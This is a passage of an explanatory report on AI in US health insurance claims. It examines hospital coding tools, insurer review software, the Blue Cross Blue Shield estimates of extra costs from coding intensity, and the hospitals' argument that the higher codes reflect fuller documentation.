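# AI in health insurance claims: extra costs, denial rates and errors that are hard to detect

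## How a health claim is paid and where AI enters

Health insurers in the United States mostly pay hospitals and doctors bill by bill. Each bill, or claim, carries codes that describe the patient's conditions and care, and those codes largely determine the price. Hospitals and doctors now use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft clinical notes and choose codes. Insurers use it to review claims and requests for prior authorisation, the approval that some treatments need before the insurer will cover them.

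Both uses have led to disputes over money. Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers blame hospitals' AI coding tools for $942 million in extra payments for similar care (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). The makers of such tools blame the billing system (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Hospitals, doctors and patients complain that insurers' software denies care the insurer should cover. Most of the evidence on both complaints comes from the United States, and payment rules differ elsewhere.

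### From the clinical note to the payment

Suppose a woman loses a lot of blood while giving birth in hospital. Her doctors' notes and lab results go into an electronic health record. After she goes home, a coder (a person, a program, or a person checking a program) uses that record to assign one code for the main reason for her stay and others for any other conditions, called secondary diagnoses. If the bleeding left her anaemic and a clinician wrote that down, the coder can add D62, the code for acute anaemia after blood loss.

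That one code can change the price of the stay. Insurers mostly pay for hospital stays by diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category with a set payment. Many DRGs come in tiers, and a secondary diagnosis that counts as a complication moves the stay to a higher-paying tier, as Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, an analysis from the insurers' side. An ordinary vaginal birth falls into one of three DRGs, numbered 805 to 807, depending on whether the claim lists a major complication, a lesser one or none. The most serious complication listed determines the tier, so the anaemia code doesn't raise the payment if the claim already has another complication of the same rank.

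Suppose a hospital receives $3,000 more for a patient in the higher tier (an invented figure). It receives the full $3,000 whether the anaemia required a blood transfusion or iron tablets, because the payment is based on the average cost of patients in that tier. Averaging avoids disputes over each item of care, but it also means that a hospital can earn more by documenting its patients more thoroughly, without treating anyone differently.

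The hospital then sends the claim to the insurer, which adjudicates it by paying in full, paying in part, or denying it. Software does much of the early checking, including whether the patient is enrolled, whether the hospital has billed the same thing twice, and whether the codes are consistent with each other. The insurer may also replace a code with a lower-paying one. This is called downcoding, and it amounts to a partial denial.

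After paying a claim, an insurer can audit it against the patient's chart and ask for money back if the chart doesn't support a code on the claim. In one audit that Wennberg and colleagues describe, an insurer had an obstetrician check whether mothers coded as having anaemia met the clinical criteria for it. Patients can appeal a denial to the insurer, and those with private cover can then ask for an external review by a body independent of the plan. Hospitals usually pursue their own payment disputes under their contracts with the insurer.

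Doctors' fees are set on a different scale. For an office or emergency visit, the doctor's claim states a visit level, up to 5, and higher levels bring higher fees. The level depends mainly on how complex the medical decisions were, though for office visits the doctor can use the time spent instead. If a doctor sees a patient for a cough and also changes a blood pressure drug, a note that covers only the cough may support only a lower level. *Administrative AI* (2026) describes how fuller notes increase the share of visits that doctors can bill as complex. The paper came out of a workshop that the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) held with hospital, insurance and technology leaders.

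### From a request to an approval

Prior authorisation comes before the care. In an example from PHTI, a doctor asks for 18 sessions of physical therapy where the guideline supports 12. The doctor's office must first find out whether the patient's plan requires approval, which is hard because the rules differ between insurers. Four large insurers between them require it for more than 5,000 procedure codes, and only 3% of those codes are on all four lists. The office then sends a form and supporting records. Only 40% of these transactions are automated, and most of the rest go by phone or fax.

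The insurer checks the paperwork and whether the treatment meets the plan's standard of medical necessity. A request can fail either check. A misspelt name delays an otherwise valid request until someone corrects it. A disagreement over whether the patient needs all 18 sessions may end in a "peer-to-peer" call, where the treating doctor argues the case with a doctor who works for the insurer. The insurer might approve 12 sessions and ask for more evidence before covering the other six. A 2024 federal rule gives Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that cover people in Medicare, the public programme mainly for those over 65) and Medicaid plans 72 hours to answer an urgent request and seven days to answer others.

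A refusal can be appealed in much the same way as a denied claim. Insurers also decide during treatment whether to keep covering it, for instance by judging whether a patient still needs a hospital bed. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from a health policy research group, calls this stage concurrent review.

### Who pays when a claim goes up

Most American workers with coverage through their job are in self-funded plans, according to KFF. In these plans the employer, rather than an insurer, pays the claims out of its own money, and it typically hires an insurance company to process them. When the birth moves up a tier, the employer pays the extra $3,000, minus whatever the patient owes.

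With 20% coinsurance, the mother would pay $600 of the extra $3,000, unless she had already reached her plan's yearly out-of-pocket limit. Everybody else in the plan pays later, through premiums. PHTI describes insurers raising premiums both in response to rising bills and in anticipation of them. An insurer that sells full cover therefore loses most from increases it did not foresee, and only until it can raise premiums. This gives insurers more reason to complain about a sudden jump in coding than about a slow rise they have already built into premiums.

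### Three kinds of software called AI

The oldest kind of program follows fixed rules. For example, a programmer may write a rule that sends any claim with code A but not code B to a reviewer, and the program applies it the same way every time. Insurers have used decision trees like this for years, for tasks such as approving treatments.

Developers fit a predictive model to records of past cases, and it then gives each new patient, claim or request a score or category, such as the chance that a claim contains an overpayment. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), produced for the federal health IT office, uses roughly this definition. Language models, the main form of generative AI in this field, produce text, such as a clinical note from a recorded conversation or an appeal letter from a chart.

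One product may combine a language model that pulls the diagnosis out of a faxed record, a predictive model that scores the request, and a fixed rule that approves every request above a certain score. A patient who is told only that the insurer used AI therefore learns very little about how it reached its decision.

The first AI tool on the providers' side is the ambient scribe, which listens to the visit and drafts the note for the clinician to check. An AI coding tool then scans the note, lab results and the patient's list of known problems, and proposes codes, including those for secondary diagnoses that a human coder might have missed. Other tools fill in prior authorisation forms, draft the argument for medical necessity and write appeals. Patients can also get AI help with writing appeals, sometimes for free.

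Insurers start using their tools when a claim or request arrives. Triage software sorts requests by difficulty. Automated checks called claim edits catch errors such as duplicate bills, and models pick out expensive claims for a human examiner. Decision-support software finds the relevant facts in a long medical record and shows them to a reviewer. Some models predict how much care a patient will need, such as the number of days in a nursing home, and a reviewer can compare a request for more days with that prediction.

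### How many hospitals and insurers use them

Hospitals have moved very fast. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country:

| Use in 2025 | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Any AI | 81% |
| Any generative AI | 77% |
| Ambient scribes | 73% |
| Predictive AI to simplify or automate billing | 53% |
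| Generative AI that produces or suggests billing codes | 45% |
| Generative AI that writes prior authorisation requests | 30% |

A year earlier, 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI integrated into their health records, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). The jump to 77% somewhat overstates the growth because the newer figure also counts tools outside the health record. The 2025 share for integrated tools alone was 61%, nearly double the earlier figure.

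Chang and colleagues found that 61% of hospitals with predictive AI used it for billing in 2024, up from 36% in 2023. Only 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in 2024, so the 61% comes to about 43% of all hospitals. The 53% for 2025 is a share of all hospitals, so it should be compared with the 43% and shows an increase.

Scribe adoption looks slightly lower in data that don't depend on hospitals' own answers. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) used customer data from Epic, the largest vendor of health records, and found that 62.6% of hospitals on Epic had a scribe or were installing one in June 2025. This figure may be too high, because a hospital counted as an adopter if its parent system had adopted. After adjustment for other differences, 70% of non-profit hospitals had the tools, compared with 29% of for-profit ones, which is evidence against the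 view that hospitals buy scribes purely to raise revenue.

The main count of health insurers using AI comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of state insurance regulators. Its *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* cover 93 companies that answered regulators in 16 states, with replies due in January 2025. Of these, 78 (84%) used AI or machine learning.

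The widely quoted 84% is a weaker guide to AI use in claims than it seems, because it counts AI used for any purpose, including marketing. It excludes simple fixed rules but includes generalised linear models, a family of statistical methods much older than the current wave of AI. Far fewer companies reported AI for the decisions in dispute. Of the 93 companies, 31 (a third) had AI in production for adjudicating claims, and 18 (about a fifth) had it for prior authorisation. Forty-two reported it for managing the use and quality of care, a category that overlaps with both.

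*2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a memo by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner on the same survey, gives higher percentages of 62% for claims adjudication and 29% for prior authorisation. These can be reproduced only by excluding companies that had no plans for AI in the area, so neither is a share of all insurers.

Among the 76 companies in the survey that sell individual policies, 52 (68%) were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorisation requests for approval, and 29 of those had it in production. Only nine (12%) were using, planning or exploring it to review requests for denial, with four in production. One company said its model could approve a request or pass it to a human reviewer, but could not deny one. This is a safeguard, but such a model still determines which requests go to a reviewer who may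 deny them.

These answers are self-reported and almost two years old. Sixteen companies expected to bring AI into prior authorisation within a year, so the number using it there is probably higher now. The survey covered only major medical policies and student plans, so the 84% does not apply to Medicare Advantage or to the self-funded plans that cover most workers with job-based insurance.

### Three meanings of "extra cost"

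When an insurer says that AI has raised costs, it usually means higher payments on claims. For example, if a hospital codes the same birth one tier higher, the bill rises by $3,000. The employer, the insurer and the patient pay the difference, though the hospital may not have provided any extra nursing. The payment rises whether or not the new code is accurate, but accuracy affects whether the hospital deserved the extra money.

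Administrative cost is what insurers and providers spend on staff time and software to process a claim or request. PHTI cites estimates of $40 to $50 for the insurer and $20 to $30 for the provider each time a provider submits a prior authorisation request. At $60 to $80 a round, a request that takes three rounds costs $180 to $240 before treatment. Unlike a higher payment for the same birth, this money pays for additional work.

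Wrong decisions can also harm patients and waste money. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses the therapy may go without it, wait months for an appeal, or pay out of pocket. An insurer can also pay for treatment that does no good. Much of this never appears in claims data, because a patient who gives up after a refusal produces no bill.

AI can lower one cost while raising another or causing more errors. A coding tool can save a hospital staff time while raising every payer's bills. An insurer's review tool can make each decision cheaper but wrongly deny more claims. The insurer's accounts would then show savings on both reviewers and the care it didn't pay for.

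## The insurers' case that hospital AI has raised claims costs

The insurers' best evidence comes from Blue Cross Blue Shield plans, which cover about one in three Americans. Their national federation, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, published two sets of figures on hospital coding in 2026, in March and September. Its data partner, Blue Health Intelligence (BHI), did the March analysis. Both organisations serve the companies that pay the bills, so they are hardly neutral, but they hold claims data on tens of millions of people, which few outsiders can match.

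Insurers argue that hospitals now classify more patients as complicated cases and collect more money for them, while the treatments listed on those claims have barely changed. The rise came as hospitals bought AI tools that search medical records for billable conditions, and insurers infer that the tools contribute to it.

The insurers would have a complaint even if every new code were accurate, because the payment for a tier reflects the cost of its average patient. If a hospital starts adding anaemic mothers who need only iron tablets to a tier, the average patient there becomes cheaper to treat, but the plan keeps paying the old rate until someone recalculates it.

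### The March 2026 estimate

Wennberg and colleagues, the BHI team, used claims for hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025 by people with private Blue Cross Blue Shield cover. They left out the first quarter of 2022 because COVID-19 would have distorted it. They kept only the DRGs that come in tiers, and counted a stay as complex if the hospital billed it in a tier for patients with major or lesser complications. They treated a rising share of complex stays as a sign of rising coding intensity, which is how ill the billed codes make patients look, whether or not the codes are right.

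In plans with about 62 million members, inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024. The insurers estimate that about 20% of that rise came from higher coding intensity without a matching increase in care. A plan that spent $1,000 per member on hospital stays in 2023 would have spent $1,090 in 2024, with $18 of the extra $90 coming from coding and the remaining $72 from other causes, such as higher prices or more admissions.

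BenefitsPRO (2026), a trade publication on employee benefits, attributed all 1.8 points to AI-powered upcoding, which means billing a more severe code than the patient's condition supports. Wennberg and colleagues, however, wrote that they were not judging whether care was appropriate or what hospitals intended, and their 20% covers all growth in coding intensity, whether or not AI contributed.

### How the case-mix calculation works

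The team estimated the cost of the shift by comparing what the plans paid in 2024–25 with what they would have paid if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–23 level. As an invented example, suppose a group of hospitals has 10,000 admissions, a complex stay costs $18,000 and any other stay costs $12,000. The share of complex stays rises from 50% to 54%.

- With 5,400 complex stays and 4,600 others, the plans pay $152.4 million.
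- With 5,000 of each, they would have paid $150 million.
- The difference is $2.4 million, or 1.6%.

A quicker way to find the difference between the two totals is to multiply the number of admissions by the rise in the share coded as complex and by the price gap: 10,000 × 0.04 × $6,000 = $2.4 million. Both totals use the same prices, so a general price rise is not counted as a change in coding.

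The calculation doesn't show why the extra 400 patients moved up a tier. If 100 of them really were sicker than the patients of two years earlier, $600,000 of the $2.4 million paid for real need, but the formula would still give $2.4 million. The team needed evidence about treatment to show that care did not keep pace. The brief contains such evidence only for anaemia after childbirth, and doesn't explain how the team accounted for treatment in the other diagnoses behind the 20%. This is the weakest step in the March estimate. The 1.8 points could be about right, but readers can't reproduce that figure from what BHI published.

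### Which hospitals changed their coding

The change varied widely between hospitals. In the tenth of hospitals where the complex share grew most, it rose 13 points, from 46.8% of admissions in the second quarter of 2022 to 59.8% in the first quarter of 2025. In the other nine-tenths, it rose 4.2 points, from 51.2% to 55.4%. Wennberg and colleagues argue that a 13-point rise in so short a time suggests a cause inside the hospitals where it occurred, and they think changes in documentation and coding are a more likely explanation than sicker patients.

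The argument is reasonable, but they grouped hospitals by growth, and the top tenth in any such ranking will have grown fast, partly through luck. The fast-growing hospitals also began 4.4 points below the rest and ended 4.4 points above them, so about half of their relative gain was catching up. Under-recording in 2022 is a poor explanation for the other half, which took them past the rest, unless the rest were under-recording too.

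The rise was less concentrated than some accounts suggest. According to Axios' *The quiet billing shift driving up health costs* (2026), the top tenth of hospitals drove most of the increase. If hospitals were all the same size, the top tenth would have contributed about 1.3 points to the overall rise and the others about 3.8, so the top tenth would account for only a quarter of it. To account for half, they would have to treat about a quarter of all the patients in the study. That is possible, since Becker's, in *BCBS study*, located the increase mainly at large health systems. But Luke Chalker, speaking for BHI to Digital Health Insights, described a shift "across the entire market but most noticeably at certain facilities", which fits the numbers better. Insurers can audit a few outliers, but if ordinary hospitals account for most of the rise, those audits will miss most of the money.

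### The postpartum anaemia test

The team chose anaemia after childbirth because complex coding had risen sharply in maternity care, and because serious cases often lead to a blood transfusion, which shows up reliably in claims. If more mothers were losing dangerous amounts of blood, transfusions should have risen along with the diagnosis.

BHI classed hospitals as high-growth if the share of their maternity admissions with the anaemia code grew by at least 30%. This group differs from the top tenth described above, though Becker's treated them as the same. The table gives shares of maternity admissions at the start and end of the study.

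| Hospitals | Anaemia code, spring 2022 | Anaemia code, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High growth in the code | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| All | 6.8% | 9.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

For every 1,000 births, the high-growth hospitals recorded 83 more anaemia diagnoses and gave four more transfusions. In 2022 they gave about one transfusion for every five diagnoses. At that rate, 83 more diagnoses would have meant about 17 more transfusions.

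The averages in the table imply that the high-growth hospitals handled somewhat more than a quarter of the births but produced about nine-tenths of the increase in use of the code. Sorting hospitals by growth in the code's use guarantees a rise in one group, but the test is still informative because transfusions didn't have to lag so far behind.

It is unclear how much this proves. Transfusions in the high-growth group rose by half, though from a very low base, so the team's description of them as "flat" is not quite right. Those hospitals had also used the anaemia code about half as often as the others in 2022, which suggests that some of them had been leaving it off. By 2025 the other hospitals recorded about seven and a half anaemia diagnoses per transfusion. At that ratio, about 9% of births in the high-growth hospitals would have carried the diagnosis, compared with the actual 12.3%.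 By this rough measure, more than half of the 8.3-point rise brought them up to ordinary practice and the rest took them beyond it. Hospitals also object that doctors treat many anaemia cases without a transfusion, an argument covered in the next section.

An audit of patients' charts avoids that objection. One Blue Cross Blue Shield plan audited charts at a hospital system that BHI had flagged as one of the largest outliers in the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of maternity admissions in which the system recorded this anaemia rose from 2.9% to 23.5%. Across all admissions, its use of the code rose from 5.8% to 10.9%, while use at other hospitals in the same market rose from 4.5% to 5.1%. The plan reviewed the maternity cases with its own obstetrician and found that fewer than 20% met established clinical criteria for postpartum anaemia.

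If the audited cases were typical of that system, at most 4.7% of its maternity patients had anaemia that met the criteria, and nearly 19% carried a diagnosis that their charts did not support. No change in the threshold for transfusion would explain that. This is the strongest single piece of evidence in the insurers' case, but it comes from one system, which the insurers picked because it looked extreme, and the reviewer worked for the company that stood to save money. Wennberg and colleagues do not give the number of charts or the criteria. The audit shows large-scale overcoding in one system but not how common it is, so it gives no basis for applying the 20% to other hospitals.

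Sources differ on whether the estimated $22 million of extra maternity spending linked to the anaemia code covers one year or three. The brief by Wennberg and colleagues gives the figure "over the timeline of this analysis", which would mean April 2022 to March 2025, and Digital Health Insights also assigned it to the study period. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, a web article for the public, puts it in a single year, and Becker's followed the article. The whole study period is the safer reading, because the brief is the original analysis and the web article is a summary of it. Both versions could still be loosely right, because the case-mix method compares a later period with a baseline. Most of the extra spending might therefore fall in the last year of data, even though the team needed three years of claims to find it.

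The web article also has a different chart of the anaemia test, which shows the diagnosis rising from 3% to 15% at high-growth hospitals and transfusions rising from 0.7% to 0.9%. The direction is the same as in the brief, but the contrast is starker. The brief's figures are preferable because it defines its groups and billing codes.

### How the insurers connect the rise to AI

The anaemia figures do not show which hospitals used AI. The insurers rely on timing, what AI companies advertise, and a comparison of hospitals known to use the tools to link the figures to AI.

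Wennberg and colleagues collected press releases and case studies in which vendors promise hospitals more revenue. One seller of ambient scribes advertises an extra $13,000 in revenue a year per clinician. SmarterDx, which makes software that looks for missed diagnoses before a hospital bills, advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent. It credits its product with $5.3 million a year in new revenue at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences and $11.3 million at McLaren Health Care. Another company, Arintra, reported a 5.1% increase in revenue at Mercyhealth.

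Vendors have an incentive to exaggerate when trying to win customers, so the amounts may be inflated. But vendors and insurers agree that hospitals that buy these tools expect to bill more. They disagree about whether the hospitals had already earned that money. LaPointe reports that the vendors say they are correcting years of incomplete records.

The association also looked at hospitals that had announced their use of AI, or whose vendors had, and often found sharp jumps in complex coding. At one hospital, the measure of complexity rose by 6.7% after the announcement, compared with 0.9% at other hospitals in the same state. This comparison is closer to a real test than the timing alone, but the association gives numbers for only one hospital, which it chose itself.

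In the fastest-growing tenth of hospitals, the complex share had already climbed from 46.8% to 54.2% by the end of 2023. More than half of the total rise therefore came in years that Wennberg and colleagues treat as a baseline from before significant AI adoption, which complicates the insurers' case. Wennberg and colleagues also cite research showing that coding intensity rose when people did nearly all the work, including a federal finding that Medicare hospital bills shifted towards higher severity between 2014 and 2019. They claim that AI makes an old practice faster and more selective. The March data are compatible with that claim but can't separate AI's effect from the older trend. Studies that compare AI adopters with other hospitals can do this better, and a later section covers them.

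### Where the $2.3 billion came from

In a March press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association said that about $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending may be tied to aggressive, AI-enabled coding, for a total of about $2.3 billion.

Neither number appears in the BHI brief, and neither the press release nor the web article explains how the association calculated them. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), from the professional association for hospital finance staff, traces both to the claims from April 2022 to March 2025. Becker's describes them as projections to the whole country. The web article does say that the association looked at all hospitals nationwide and found that some had the same billing patterns as known AI users. These hospitals had some of the largest jumps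 in complexity and payments.

If the association built the totals by adding up the excess at every hospital that resembled an AI user, the method is seriously flawed. It would identify probable AI users by a rise in their coding, then count that rise as a cost of AI. The total would also include hospitals that had hired more coders or trained their doctors to write fuller notes. The association may have used a more careful method, but it hasn't published enough to tell.

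The period is also unclear. HFMA treats the $2.3 billion as the increase over three years, but the web article introduces the sums right after a passage about 2024 payments, so a reader could take them for one year's cost. Spread over 62 million members, $663 million is about $10.70 each. For that to equal the 1.8% rise from coding, hospital stays would have to cost just under $600 per member per year. Wennberg and colleagues report the 9% increase without the dollar amounts needed to check this, so the brief doesn't settle which period is right.

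The outpatient figure, $1.67 billion, is the weaker of the two and makes up more than 70% of the total. BHI's brief covers only hospital stays, so it has no outpatient claims, no outpatient version of the case-mix calculation and no test of whether outpatient treatment kept pace. The association's web article links the $1.67 billion to "more aggressive coding practices" in a line that doesn't mention AI, while the press release ties both sums to AI. HFMA's account says AI-enabled coding "drove" the $2.3 billion. The claim gets stronger with each wording, but the evidence is the same. The inpatient figure has at least a published analysis of related data behind it, but the $2.3 billion should not be used as an estimate of what AI has cost.

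### The September 2026 analysis

In its second round of figures, which covers claims up to the end of 2025, the association estimates that more complex coding of hospital stays added $942 million to the costs of Blue Cross Blue Shield companies. According to Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs, Blue Cross insurers*, this is the combined extra spending in 2024 and 2025 compared with the 2023 level. Descriptions of it as a cost "from 2023 to 2025" use 2023 as the baseline.

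About 70% of it, $653 million, came from secondary diagnoses that moved stays into higher-paying categories. In a release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), the association says AI would favour these diagnoses because they can rest on a single laboratory value, which makes them easy for software to detect. A busy human coder may overlook one abnormal blood result in a chart of several hundred pages, whereas a program can check every result for every patient and propose a diagnosis whenever one falls outside the normal range. Some of those results will reflect a real illness that the hospital used to leave off the bill, while others will have returned to normal by the next morning without treatment.

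This time the clinical example was major bowel surgery. Among these patients, diagnoses of partial blockage of the intestine rose by 55% between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33%. Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president for clinical affairs, told reporters that treatment had not increased to match. For example, more of the patients had an anaemia diagnosis, but transfusions did not go up. These increases are relative, so their effect on the bill depends on how common each diagnosis was at the start. A 55% rise could take a diagnosis from 2% of patients to 3.1%, or from 20% to 31%.

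The September work improves on the March figures in some ways. It states a baseline year, follows the trend through most of the period in which hospitals adopted generative AI, and finds the gap between diagnosis and treatment in a second branch of medicine. It also drops the outpatient estimate. Bowel surgery is a useful addition because the patients have all had the same kind of major operation, which removes some of the differences between them, though surgeons may operate on older or frailer people than they did three years earlier.

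The case for AI as the cause is not much stronger than in March. The association points out that complex coding grew while AI coding tools spread to more than 60% of hospital systems, but this only shows that both rose. Its staff were more careful than the headlines. Chalker, by then speaking for the association, told CNBC that many factors contribute to coding intensity and that AI tools appear to be "playing a role". Hashmi rightly asked why complex coding would grow faster at one of two similar hospitals with similar patients. Muoio quotes her view that there may be "an element of correct coding" but that upcoding with the help of technology is more likely. The association did not estimate how much of the increase was correct coding. The American Hospital Association rejects the analysis for lack of context.

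Niasse says the network consists of 31 companies that cover more than 100 million people. If the $942 million came from all 31, it comes to less than $5 per person per year. The total is a lot of money for hospitals to collect if they did nothing extra for it, but it would account for very little of a family's premium. It can't be added to the $2.3 billion from March, because the two estimates overlap in time, use different baselines and probably count many of the same hospital stays.

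The insurers want payment rules to change as well as the coding. Wennberg and colleagues call for clearer expectations that tie coded severity to objective clinical signs and treatment. Under such a rule, a hospital might receive the higher payment for an anaemic mother only if her haemoglobin had fallen below a set level and she had received treatment for it. This would address the overpayment whether a person or a program had proposed the code. The association also says it is helping its member companies look for unusual coding patterns and set expectations for hospitals that use the tools.

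### What insurers have told investors

Insurers outside the Blue Cross Blue Shield network have made similar complaints, mostly in speeches to investors and with much less data. The clearest examples come from Centene, which focuses on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. Its chief executive, Sarah London, told an investor conference that in some places patients who arrive at emergency departments with "a fever, all of a sudden all have sepsis", a life-threatening response to infection. PYMNTS's *AI Deployed by Both Hospitals and Insurers in Payment War* reports the remark as part of Centene's complaint that hospitals use AI billing software aggressively and perhaps improperly.

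London has a reason to hold this opinion, because blaming hospitals' software for lost profit is more comfortable than blaming premiums that the company set too low. The complaint could still be right. Sepsis is well suited to the test BHI ran for anaemia, because it usually calls for prompt antibiotics, close monitoring and sometimes intensive care. Centene could check its own claims to see whether patients with the new diagnoses received this treatment. London's quoted remark includes no such figures and no count of patients.

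Andrew Asher, Centene's chief financial officer, told a Deutsche Bank conference that hospitals seemed to have become better organised than insurers at using AI for coding. He added that "we're going to catch up to that" (STAT, 2025).

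## The hospitals' case that the higher codes are accurate

Hospitals agree that they bill for more complicated patients than they used to, but they argue that the bills are right. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published in August, makes this argument most fully. The association says that patients are older and have more chronic disease, that simple cases have moved to outpatient care and left harder cases on the wards, and that coding guidelines have changed. It also says that AI helps staff to record conditions precisely, while people still check the codes. Companies that sell the AI tools rely mostly on the argument about precise records, and LaPointe reports their view that hospitals under-documented their patients for years.

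Hospitals claim both that patients are sicker and that they used to leave conditions out of patients' records. The second claim would explain the higher codes even if patients were no sicker than before. Both may be true, but they need different evidence, and the insurers' anaemia data weaken the first much more than the second.

### Whether patients are sicker

The hospital association's main figure is a rise of about 5% in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. The index is the average DRG weight of a hospital's stays, and DRGs for stays that usually cost more have higher weights. The association calls the index a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the billed codes determine the DRG, so the index also rises when a hospital codes the same patients more fully. Using the index to show that higher codes reflect sicker patients is therefore circular.

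The American Hospital Association's *Costs of Caring 2026* (2026) also attributes 19% of the growth in hospital expenses from 2019 to 2024 to sicker patients, as measured by a higher case-mix index. It attributes 36% to treating more patients and 45% to higher costs per stay, such as wages and drugs. The index values come from Medicare, so they are weak evidence about privately insured patients. The method also can't distinguish sicker patients from fuller coding. Suppose a hospital treats the same patients at the same total cost in both years, but its index rises by 5% because it codes them more fully. The method would attribute a 5% rise in expenses to sicker patients, offset by a fall of about 5% in the cost of treating a patient of given severity.

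Timing is a bigger problem for the argument. *Postpandemic Recovery of Case Mix Index and Risk-Adjusted Mortality in US Hospitals* (DeRienzo, Levine and colleagues, 2025) followed 715 hospitals from late 2019 to early 2024. The team came from the hospital association and Vizient, a company that holds data on more than 1,300 hospitals. The case mix index went from 1.70 to 1.79, which matches the 5%. But it climbed only until the end of 2020, as COVID-19 filled hospitals with very ill people, and then drifted down. The jump in 2020 does not explain why the share of complex stays in the Blue Cross Blue Shield data rose between spring 2022 and early 2024, by 9.3 points at the fastest-growing hospitals and by 2.9 points at the others.

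The index has barely moved since. It was still 5% above its late-2019 level in mid-2025, according to the American Hospital Association's *Hospitals Continue to Improve Performance on Key Patient Safety Measures* (2025), which covers 705 hospitals. This doesn't support the insurers' case much either, because a surge in coding across all patients should have raised the index. But the drop in COVID-19 patients may have hidden a rise among other patients, whatever its cause.

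DeRienzo and colleagues found that deaths fell from 100% of the expected number to 80%. Coding can't change how many patients die, but it does affect the expected number, which depends on how ill patients look in their records, so the ratio isn't an independent check on the codes. A hospital that records more illness raises its expected deaths, and its ratio improves even if just as many patients die. The team acknowledges that coding changes could bias the result.

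A better argument is that the move to outpatient care can raise the complex share of admissions without any change in coding, which the insurers' method would count as extra spending. Suppose hospitals admit 100 people for an operation, 20 of them with complications. Surgeons then start sending 50 of the uncomplicated patients home the same day. The same 20 people with complications now make up 40% of admissions instead of 20%. With a price gap of $6,000 between tiers, the insurers' case-mix calculation would show 50 × 0.20 × $6,000 = $60,000 in extra spending. Wennberg and colleagues could have ruled this out by also reporting complex stays per 1,000 members.

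This can't explain the anaemia figures, because most women still give birth as inpatients. Ageing also doesn't explain much of the trend in these data. Most Americans move to Medicare at 65, so the privately insured population can't age the way the Medicare population does.

Changes in coding guidelines also do not easily explain the higher codes for hospital stays. In Digital Health Insights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026), Jennifer Holloman of the hospital association objects that the insurers left out recent changes affecting visit codes. Those changes could matter for the insurers' outpatient estimate, but visit levels do not determine the DRG for a hospital stay. A national rule change would also apply to every hospital, so it would not make the anaemia code three times as common at some hospitals while leaving it almost flat at the rest.

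### The under-documentation argument

The claim that hospitals used to leave real conditions off their bills is harder to dismiss. Shawn Stack, an analyst at the hospital finance association HFMA, says that hospitals spent the past decade building programmes to make records more complete, and that many AI tools find conditions already in the chart. According to HFMA, the research firm Trilliant Health suggests that doctors may have under-coded for reasons including incomplete notes, poor coding habits and fear of the False Claims Act, which prohibits false bills to the federal government. A program that searches the whole chart would raise the codes in such cases without anybody cheating.

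Keisha Downes, who manages part of the billing at the Beth Israel Lahey hospital system, responds to the insurers' question by asking why hospitals under-represented complexity for so long (Gale, 2026, *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges*).

Trilliant goes further and argues that fraud is an unlikely explanation, because it would take a conspiracy among toolmakers or among doctors at unrelated hospitals. But unrelated hospitals can drift toward higher codes without conspiring, because they face the same payment rules and buy similar products. A code can also be inaccurate without fraud, if a program proposes a doubtful diagnosis and a hurried coder accepts it. The American Hospital Association (2026) itself recommended to federal regulators that vendors test AI coding tools for hallucinations, meaning plausible output that the record does not support.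 Trilliant also points out that a scribe's detailed record of the visit gives an auditor more evidence for checking the claim, which should help both sides.

### Three ways an added diagnosis can raise a bill

The insurers' word "upcoding" and the hospitals' word "accuracy" both cover cases that need separating. Consider three mothers whose claims now include anaemia:

- A program picks up a low haemoglobin result from a diluted blood sample. A second test is normal, but the code stays on the claim. The diagnosis is false.
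- A mother feels dizzy after losing blood. Her doctor gives her iron through a drip and keeps her in for another day, but the note mentions only the bleeding. A program spots the gap and the doctor confirms anaemia. The diagnosis is true, and the hospital would once have missed it.
- A mother's haemoglobin is slightly low after the birth. She feels well and goes home on time without treatment. The diagnosis is true but changes nothing in her care.

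Each code adds $3,000 to the payment in the invented example used earlier. Only the mother with the drip received extra care to match.

National coding rules already exclude some of these diagnoses. In RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, Cheryl Ericson, a nurse who specialises in clinical documentation, writes that a hospital may report a secondary diagnosis if it required clinical evaluation, treatment, a diagnostic procedure, a longer stay, or more nursing or monitoring. The rules exclude false diagnoses, and also the code for the mother who went home on time if staff did nothing beyond the usual blood test.

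But if a doctor had ordered one more blood test because of the patient's low result, the hospital could argue that the anaemia required evaluation. One inexpensive test would then justify the whole $3,000. Ericson is stricter in her own work and doesn't ask a doctor about possible anaemia when the only evidence is routine monitoring. She also concedes that some consultants have stretched the criteria and that some hospitals may over-report the condition.

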